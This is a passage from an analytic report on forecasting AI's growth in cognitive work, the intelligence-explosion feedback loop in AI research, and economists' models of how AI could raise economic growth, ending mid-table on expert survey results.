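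Software efficiency is the amount of useful output that developers get from the same hardware. Analysts usually infer it from the cost of reaching a fixed standard of performance, which Epoch AI estimates has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the standard. Part of that fall comes from better hardware, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. A tenfold fall in cost over a year therefore means less than a sevenfold gain from software. Multiplying the full tenfold by the growth in chip performance counts some hardware progress twice.

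Quality is the weakest part of the accounting, because no formula converts capability scores into a quantity of work. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models came out in September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Those five points may make no difference to drafting routine emails, but they could allow a model to prove a theorem that it otherwise couldn't.

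### How large a share of the world's thinking?

One way around the problem is to count hours of work and ignore quality. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, since this component currently limits AI chip production. They estimate how many chips that memory could supply and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. With today's best models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. These could match the hours of 8 billion workers, because an agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

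These figures describe capacity, and a lot of it may sit idle or go to other uses, such as laboratories' training and experiments. Customers would also have to want all those hours. If only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if their revenue grew fivefold each year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye therefore think a glut of computing power is possible. Another analysis from Epoch AI warns of a shortage instead, because demand is growing much faster than supply.

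A simple calculation shows what the growth rates imply. Suppose AI does 1% as much cognitive work as all people put together, and the human total stays the same. The time AI needs to catch up is:

years to match people = ln(1 / starting share) / ln(annual growth factor)

| AI's starting share | At 4.6-fold growth a year | At 2.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 1% | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
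| 0.1% | 4.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.01% | 6.0 years | 10.1 years |

The 1% is an assumption, because nobody has measured the real share. Narayanan estimates that AI raised American labour productivity by less than 1% in 2025, which suggests that the assumption was a little high at the time, even for a rich country. The share also differs a lot between fields and can change quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

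If the true share is a hundred times smaller, the wait doubles. That would matter a lot to anyone planning for it, but it is a surprisingly small change for a hundredfold error. Whether growth continues at these rates matters more than the exact share.

Whether machine and human work are interchangeable matters even more. If they are, the world's supply of thinking doubles when AI matches the human total, and reaches 5.6 times the human total a year later if AI grows 4.6-fold. If AI can do only half the work in every project, people who hand over that half can finish at most twice as many projects, however much AI they have. In general, if people must still do a fraction *h* of the work, AI can multiply total output by at most 1/*h*. This limit varies by field and rises as AI learns to do more of the work, so a forecaster needs some idea of when that will happen.

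### The comparison with the brain

In 2020 AI couldn't do any of a researcher's job, so there was little point in measuring its performance on that work. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the human brain as a guide instead. Her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when somebody would be able to afford it.

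Cotra first estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second, a figure that could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so growing up takes around 10^24 calculations, which was her lowest anchor. Her highest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10^41. Between them she put several estimates of the computation needed to train an artificial neural network roughly as powerful as a brain. She gave each anchor a weight, projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms better and budgets larger, and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

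Developers have since trained models with far more computation than the lowest anchor, the lifetime figure. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train, about twenty times that figure, and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, or five hundred times. Neither could do everything a 30-year-old can. The obvious explanation is that current methods learn far less efficiently than people do. But this also shows the approach's main weakness, that knowing how much computation a brain uses doesn't tell anyone how to use it as well. Because the estimate spans 17 orders of magnitude, it also depends mostly on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgement.

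Two approaches have largely replaced forecasts based on the brain's computing power. Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff kept the idea of a computing requirement, but had AI automate a growing share of tasks instead of arriving all at once. Other forecasters stopped using the brain as a benchmark and extrapolated from what AI can already do. METR measures how long people need for the tasks that AI completes about half the time, and by early 2025 that length had been doubling roughly every seven months. If that continued, AI would manage many tasks that take people a month between 2028 and 2031. Sarma and colleagues think the most useful early sign of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research, and suggest that anyone with a long timeline should reconsider it if AI automates more than half of that research.

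### Forethought's calculation

The most detailed attempt to work out what happens once AI can do research is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought. It measures AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. For AI, the paper multiplies two trends as they stood in early 2025:

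2.5 (computing power for running AI) × 10 (efficiency of running it) = 25-fold growth a year

The tenfold figure comes mainly from prices. In late 2022, a million tokens (word fragments) from GPT-3.5 cost $20, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. Some of that drop came from cheaper hardware, and 25-fold is probably too high for the reason given above. But the paper leaves out improvements after the main training run, such as better use of tools, which by its estimate might add another factor of three.

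The paper also says that AI research effort is growing about 600 times faster than human research effort, based on dividing an annual increase of 2,400% by one of 4%. Comparing how often each doubles is fairer for two exponential trends, and by that measure AI research effort is growing about 80 times faster. The choice of measure affects the paper's claim that total research effort would still grow far faster than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. A hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, which is still fast. But if AI research effort took 100 times as long to double, it would grow by only 3.3% a year, slower than human research effort.

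The next step is to assume that AI reaches parity, meaning that AI systems together can do almost all the cognitive work in research, and to ask how much research effort would grow in the decade after that.

| Annual growth after parity | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
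| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| Total growth over ten years | About 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

More research effort doesn't produce progress in proportion. Easy discoveries come first, so later ones take more work, and researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other. After allowing for both effects, the paper finds that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over ten years to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. It rounds this up to 1,000-fold, then adds another factor of ten because physical experiments and equipment would hold things back. The conservative scenario still exceeds the resulting 10,000-fold by a factor of a thousand. (In one passage the low estimate is ten billion-fold, which doesn't match the paper's own table. The argument works with either number.)

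The margin is so large that errors in the growth rates hardly matter, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about parity. If people still had to do a tenth of the steps in research, effort could rise at most tenfold, far short of 600-fold. The paper's best counterargument is that progress doesn't have to be even. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance enormously while drug trials took as long as ever, and the average could still come to a century's worth. That seems right, but it leaves open the effect on the economy, and a century of progress concentrated in fields that need no laboratory would look very different from the last one, which included antibiotics, jet aircraft and nuclear power.

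### When AI improves AI

In the aggressive scenario, AI systems do the research that makes AI more efficient. After each improvement, a laboratory can run more AI researchers on the same number of chips, and they find the next improvement sooner. Most research tools speed up research only once, but AI could keep speeding it up, depending on how hard each new improvement is to find.

Economists summarise that difficulty in one number, usually called *r*: how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Let *K* be all the research done so far and *S* the efficiency of the software. If *S* is proportional to *K*^*r*, and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, then:

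growth rate of S = constant × S^(1 − 1/r)

This is the growth equation that Roodman fitted to world output, with *b* equal to 1 − 1/*r*. Each doubling takes less time than the last when *r* is above one, because *b* is then positive, but when *r* is below one, *b* is negative and each doubling takes longer, even though the AI keeps improving. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

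| Value of *r* | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. From the same starting point, that gain takes either three years or a thousand years, depending on one number.

The evidence on *r* comes from past software progress in areas where researchers can estimate both the effort and the gains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* interprets this evidence as showing that doubling research effort generally more than doubles efficiency, and puts the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. There are good reasons not to put it higher. In the past, the number of chips grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the gains credited to research effort may have come from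 being able to run more experiments. *r* could also start above one and fall below it once the easier improvements are gone.

By one rough measure, language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do, which suggests that there is still much to improve. The loop could therefore produce several years of very fast progress even if it eventually stalls.

### What could slow it down

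Money is probably the most immediate limit on hardware. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If the computing power of new chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year while the amount a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold, spending has to grow by about 68% a year. After five years it would reach $13 trillion a year, more than a tenth of what the world now produces. AI would need the same five years to go from 1% of human cognitive work to 100% if it grew 2.5-fold a year. Investors might pay if AI were earning trillions by then, but they would have to commit much of the money beforehand. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies was about to exceed the cash their businesses generate.

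The largest training runs also can't keep growing as they have. Their computing power has risen fivefold a year since 2020, about twice as fast as the world's supply, so the biggest runs use nearly twice as large a share of that supply each year. Laboratories can keep this up for a while by outbidding other users. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Eventually, though, the share used for these runs has to stop rising, and they can then grow only as fast as the supply.

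Two estimates suggest that electricity and other physical limits will start to slow AI's growth in the early 2030s. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes around two years to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects training runs to grow another 10,000-fold before power and other constraints stop them, which would take a little under six years if they grew fivefold a year. Epoch AI found that shortages of power, chips and data could probably be overcome until 2030. If AI matched human researchers before these limits took hold, there would be far more researchers to work on overcoming them.

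Developers have also worried for years about running out of text to train on. So far they have partly avoided this limit through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training process rewards successful answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 predict text about equally well, but that GPT-4o scores 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scores 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, so it may do less for research that depends on judgement.

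The need to run experiments is the limit most likely to stop the feedback loop. AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas for better training methods. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) includes an estimate that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments. If a laboratory had ten times as many AI researchers and the same number of chips, each researcher could run only a tenth as many experiments. The standard reply is that better researchers would waste fewer experiments, test ideas on small models first, and get more out of existing data. This would help, but nobody knows by how much. The gain could easily be tenfold, but the loop needs improvements to continue over many doublings.

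### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Two kinds of evidence from 2026 bear on this: how much researchers use AI, and whether models are improving faster.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work, roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. In May the agents were still working fewer hours than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and such spending has recently doubled about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

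That doesn't mean OpenAI's research is going four times faster. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to intervene at least once in more than half of the cases, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had a lot more chips. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time.

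Evidence that models are improving faster comes from pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any reinforcement learning. The usual form is log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

A model's pretraining loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the probability given to the right token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterward.

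A feedback loop would produce a sudden speed-up, but delayed progress in pretraining could also explain this one. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended those struggles, which appeared around March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. The bend in METR's graph comes at almost exactly the same time. If gw is right, the speed-up is mostly a delayed catch-up and will fade.

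METR researchers noted in December that OpenAI's loss figures break from their earlier trend while two general capability indices do not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They hypothesize that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Loss also leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Progress in loss can therefore speed up or stall without the finished product doing the same.

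The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), breaks the Epoch Capabilities Index down by company and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's speed-up, but agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning at different times. A real feedback loop should speed up progress repeatedly, but each company's progress has sped up only once so far.

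## How much would extra intelligence raise economic growth?

If AI's share of the world's thinking grows as fast as the chip figures suggest, output should grow faster too, but economists disagree widely about how much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a budget model from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which AI adds less than 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the long run. It also cites economist Anton Korinek's model of a world with AGI, in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year.

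Some of the gap arises because the models assume different levels of AI capability. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the low estimates consider only systems like GPT-4, while the high ones assume AGI. But this can't explain the whole gap, because Karger and colleagues found that the experts they surveyed disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly AI would improve.

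### Acemoglu's formula

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024. His formula is:

productivity gain = share of output in affected tasks × average cost saving

Suppose a firm spends 5% of its budget on translation, and AI makes translation 20% cheaper. The firm's total costs fall by 1%, so it can produce about 1% more with the same resources. The same calculation works for a whole economy as long as the changes are small, a standard result called Hulten's theorem.

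Acemoglu calculated each half of the formula from two other estimates. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) kept his method but raised three of the four estimates.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour in those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of their value | 57% | 57% |
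| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Extra growth a year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The change to the first input matters most because it triples the result. Acemoglu's figure comes from a study of which tasks a language model could speed up considerably. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study that compared AI's abilities with the abilities each job requires, which makes far more work appear exposed to AI.

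The 23% comes from research on computer vision and assumes that AI never gets cheaper. Aghion and Bunel instead assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% after ten years. To estimate the labour saving, they also include an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster. Acemoglu had excluded that experiment because the task was too narrow. His 27% seems to rely on the 14% gain that customer-service workers made in their first month with an AI assistant, which later rose to about 25%.

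Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year when they use the lowest and highest plausible values for every input. They also made a historical comparison that doesn't use the formula. AI would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the American IT boom, and 1.3 if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s. (Karger and colleagues quote the paper's range as 0.5 to 1.3, which fits neither calculation.) All these gains stop once everybody has adopted AI.

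### What AI progress has overtaken

The 23% figure is now the most outdated. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling by a factor of at least nine each year, so even the 22% annual decline that Aghion and Bunel assumed looks very slow.

The estimate of labour saved is also out of date, at least for some work. The experiments behind it measured how much faster people worked with a chatbot, but agents now finish some tasks alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. An AI laboratory is about the most favourable workplace for AI, so this is weak evidence about the average office. The share of work exposed to AI has probably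 risen too, though AI still can't do a lot of physical work.

Newer inputs to the same formula give higher estimates. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic got 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. If AI were worth using in 80% of exposed tasks and saved 80% of the labour in them, the formula would give a gain of 22% over ten years, or about two percentage points a year, with Aghion and Bunel's other inputs unchanged.

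But this formula can't produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. Even if AI could do every task, was always worth its cost, and saved all the labour, the formula would give a gain of 57% over ten years, or 4.6% a year. This is partly because the formula only works for small changes. A firm that halves its costs can make twice as much for the same money, but the formula gives it a gain of only 50%.

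Acemoglu's paper also leaves out invention. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the paper's biggest problem and argues that research that uses more computing could by itself double productivity growth. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *AI in Research & Development*, also thinks the effect on research may be AI's most important economic effect, because it could change the growth rate itself.

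### When some tasks stay slow

Unautomated work limits the output of the whole economy, just as it limits research. An architects' office might split its hours evenly between drawings and site visits, with every project needing both in the same proportions. If drawings became free and instant, the office could finish at most twice as many projects. More generally, if a share *s* of the work becomes free and people move to the rest, output rises to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. That limit is tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%, so automating the last few per cent of the work raises it far more than automating the first half.

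Proportions are rarely that rigid. With free drawings, the office might test each design much more thoroughly on a screen and visit the site less often. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, firms use about 10 × σ per cent more of it relative to them. For σ below one:

output multiple = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

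| Share of work that becomes free | σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times | 5.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were one or more, no task would be essential, and making a single task free would make output infinite. This is a good reason to think σ is below one.

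The most detailed recent work on these bottlenecks is by two Stanford economists, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call tasks "weak links", because the scarcest one limits what an economy can produce. Their version of the formula has a smaller exponent:

output multiple = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth.

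This is much lower than the 1.8 times in the table because Jones and Tonetti hold the output of every other task fixed, so the lawyers and programmers whom AI replaces add nothing elsewhere. The table assumes that they all move to the remaining work and do it as well as the people already there. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to the first few years, since a lawyer can't quickly become an electrician, but over decades people do change occupations.

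The choice of σ matters at least as much, and nobody has measured it directly between tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review by two Epoch AI researchers, uses a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from a study of how easily American firms substitute machines for workers. At the top of that range, making half of all work free would multiply output about 200-fold, which is hard to believe. The range is probably too high for tasks, because firms automate more tasks when wages rise, and this makes machines and workers look more interchangeable in the data than tasks are with one another.

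The history of computing provides some support for a low value. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a pocket device now holds 100 million times as many transistors as a computer did in the early 1970s, but IT still accounts for only a few per cent of American national income. As computing gets cheaper, people buy much more of it but don't spend a growing share of their income on it, so each further improvement applies to a small part of the economy.

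Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of his essay, emphasises that he holds this view even though he accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly.

### Workers that an economy can build

The formulas for weak links describe a single gain from a given amount of automation. Erdil and Besiroglu base their case for explosive growth mostly on reinvestment. Like Davidson, they argue that if AI can do people's jobs, an economy can use its extra output to build more AI workers.

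If AI can do every job, doubling the number of AI workers, factories and power stations should double output, because the economy could build a second copy of everything. Some of the extra output would fund research, and the resulting inventions would raise output again. Each doubling of inputs would therefore more than double output, which gives Roodman's growth equation with *b* above zero.

This loop weakens as ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't necessarily stop. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimates, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that each doubling of research effort improves technology by about 0.32 doublings, which is roughly 25%. Doubling every input, including research, would multiply output by about 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. Some inputs, such as land, are fixed. Even if doubling everything else raised output by only 60%, better technology would bring the total increase to a factor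 of 1.6 × 1.25, or 2. Growth accelerates as long as this factor is above two.

When the stock of chips is fixed, nothing else is growing, so AI software has to meet the much stricter condition that *r* exceeds one. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, fully automated research would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. They add that the loop probably fails if experiments need ever more computing power as models grow, and that nobody knows whether they do.

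Erdil and Besiroglu's next argument needs no inventions at all. If AI workers are cheap enough, an economy can grow explosively just by building more of them. With technology standing still, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year when:

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

An economy that invests a fairly normal 20% of its output needs AI workers that cost no more than $15,000 each. Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at almost exactly that price by assuming that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 calculations a second, at 2023 prices. If the brain does ten times as much, the price is $150,000 and no realistic level of investment is enough. But the amount of computing a dollar buys rises by about 49% a year, so a tenfold error would delay the result by only about six years.

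The calculation leaves out the cost of the robots needed to replace workers such as plumbers. It also assumes that AI software becomes as efficient as the brain. Erdil and Besiroglu raise a subtler problem. Doubling the population normally doubles output without making anybody richer, but AI workers don't consume anything, so people would have to want many times more of the goods and services that already exist. They answer that if everyone lived as the richest people do now, output would be many times larger without any new technology. That seems right for housing and medical care, but less so for food.

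Their last argument uses the one-off gains in the table. If σ is 0.5 and AI makes 90% of tasks free, output rises a hundredfold. That is growth of 58% a year if spread over ten years, but an average of less than 30% if spread over more than about eighteen. They put less weight on this argument because AI's work is never free. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. Li and Bye project more agents than that by the end of 2027, so this limit is rising quickly, although those agents can't yet do everything a worker does.

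### Laws, land and slow automation

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, physical limits, slow automation and unreliable AI. They judge that most of these are unlikely to prevent it on their own.

Laws could restrict the training of large models, stop AI from using certain data, or require people to make particular decisions in hospitals and courts. If tasks had to be done in fixed proportions and the law reserved 10% of them for people, output could still rise tenfold. Explosive growth of 30% a year could therefore last about nine years before the rule stopped it. Slow approvals might do more to prevent explosive growth, because a tenfold rise over thirty years is only 8% a year.

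Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments would keep such rules for decades, since the potential gains are huge and cheaper training would make the rules harder to enforce. They cite Britain's ban on exporting machinery and letting skilled workers emigrate, which smugglers and migrants evaded from the 1780s until its repeal in the 1840s. The comparison is weak because the ban tried to keep technology from foreigners, while British factories were free to use it. Restrictions on nuclear power are closer to what a country might do with AI at home, and some have lasted for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that AI would be worth far more than nuclear power, and that its military value would make countries afraid to hold back.

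The economy is far from its physical limits. By their figures, the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. Output could therefore grow roughly a hundredfold even if each unit still needed as much land and energy as it does now. At 30% growth a year, the economy would reach that level in less than two decades.

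How quickly firms can build things is a more immediate limit. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% at its peak, so explosive growth would have to be twice as fast as that peak. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help firms build, but they don't show how it would shorten the time concrete takes to set or an electrical transformer takes to arrive. Many such delays would have to shrink at once.

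Slow automation would also spread out the gains. If AI took 80 years to raise output 10,000-fold, growth would average about 12% a year. They think the process could plausibly take about 30 to 40 years at most, and expect growth to be fastest near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. But they concede that work that requires robots may take much longer to automate than work on a screen.

They find the objection that AI may be unreliable harder to dismiss. If people had to keep doing a quarter of all tasks because nobody could trust AI with them, and σ were as low as one third, output would rise only eightfold. They consider both assumptions pessimistic, but accept that the two together could prevent explosive growth.

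Even if each objection is unlikely to be decisive, it can be likely that at least one is. With nine independent objections, each with a 10% chance of being decisive, that chance would be 61%. The real objections overlap because many depend on σ, so the combined chance would be lower. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. That figure covers both steps, so the odds given AI that can broadly replace workers must be better than even, although Karger and colleagues describe the figure as the chance given such AI. In 2021 Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, assuming that sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

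### Bottlenecks and feedback in one model

Jones and Tonetti have also built a model that includes both the weak links and the feedback from invention. They based it on the history of automation. Because no good data on that history exist, they had ChatGPT list essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades, a measurement they call "heroic".

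By their estimates, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most growth came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, even if the machines it already used had kept improving as they did. These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half as fast, the machines' minimum advantage across American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

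Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth. In their model, automation raises output, some of that output funds research, and the research makes more automation worthwhile. They ran the simulation with two rates of machine improvement.

| | AI continues the historical pattern | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
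| Growth at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |

These figures come from the March 2026 draft, which Jones and Tonetti call preliminary. In his slides for a talk in May, Jones gave 13% instead of 9.6% for 2040. The fast scenario already looks too fast for this decade, since American output per hour was growing in late 2026 at about half the scenario's starting rate. The scenario's dates make more sense as years counted from whenever machines in general start to improve the way computers do.

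The two futures differ so much because of one number, Φ, which measures how strongly extra output feeds back into more output through research and new machines. When Φ is below one, growth eventually settles at:

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

The historical pattern gives a Φ of 0.95. With the population growing by 1% a year, economic growth would eventually reach 19% a year, though it would take centuries to get close. If Φ were 0.90, the limit would be 9%. If it were above one, growth would explode. A small error in the historical data could therefore completely change the long-run forecast while hardly affecting the forecast for the next few decades.

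The fast scenario has a Φ of 2.06. With *b* equal to Φ − 1, the simple formula puts infinite output about 23 years away (1/(1.06 × 4.2%)). In the full simulation, output takes about 40 years to become infinite, because the tasks that still need people hold back the rest.

Long-run growth depends on whether AI can take over the last few per cent of tasks. Jones and Tonetti give examples that might resist automation for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or calming a confused patient with dementia at night. If 5% of tasks always need people, making the other 95% free raises output about 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If AI eventually does everything, growth explodes. In the historical scenario, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so no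 one could use growth statistics to tell which one was coming.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation to come sooner than even the fast scenario allows. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the wider disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint on growth. Jones and Tonetti base their speeds on past data, and the record of computers before 2023 may not show how quickly machines that can learn new tasks will automate work. But someone who expects 30% growth by 2040 needs a reason to think that AI will also take over the slowest tasks by then, and progress in programming and mathematics is weak evidence that it will take over work such as teaching kindergarten.

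The same problem arises inside AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that simpler models combine: AI can do a larger share of research tasks, or do more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. A lasting acceleration needs both. If only the work per chip increases, the tasks that AI can't do soon limit overall progress. If only the share of tasks increases, a fixed stock of chips has less computing power for each task. Models that ignore the distinction imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than one of the best researchers in the field. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

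## What do experts and forecasters expect now?

Growth models can't predict when AI will take over the slowest tasks, so forecasts of its effects still depend largely on judgement, which several surveys collect from people with relevant knowledge. On average, AI experts think AI will probably matter at least as much as the internet by 2040. Economists still expect economic growth to stay close to its recent rate, while some of the people who build AI or study its risks expect enormous changes within about three years.

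### How large a change by 2040?

The best source on scale is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. Each month, the institute sends questions to computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. It also surveys about 60 superforecasters, who have a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts, and about 1,400 members of the public. Panellists give probabilities or dates and explain their reasoning in writing.

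In April and May 2026 the panel rated AI's impact on society by 2040 on Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where each level has ten times the impact of the one below. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 (the internet and electricity), 24% to level 9 (agriculture) and 11% to level 10 (the rise of humans), for a 70% chance of a change at least as large as the internet. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%, or 65.5% in total.

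The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier, so the institute could compare the answers of people who took part both times.

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters' rise of 0.39 levels means about 2.5 times the impact on this scale. Their most common choice for the likeliest outcome was level 7 in 2025 and level 8 by 2026. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. But among experts and superforecasters together, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Since large falls were nearly as common as large rises, some of the movement probably comes from people answering a vague question differently the second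 time.

The experts' probabilities imply an expected impact much larger than the internet's, even though their average level is near 8, which is about the internet's level. The table again counts a level-8 technology as 100 units.

| Level | Experts' probability | Impact in units | Probability × impact |
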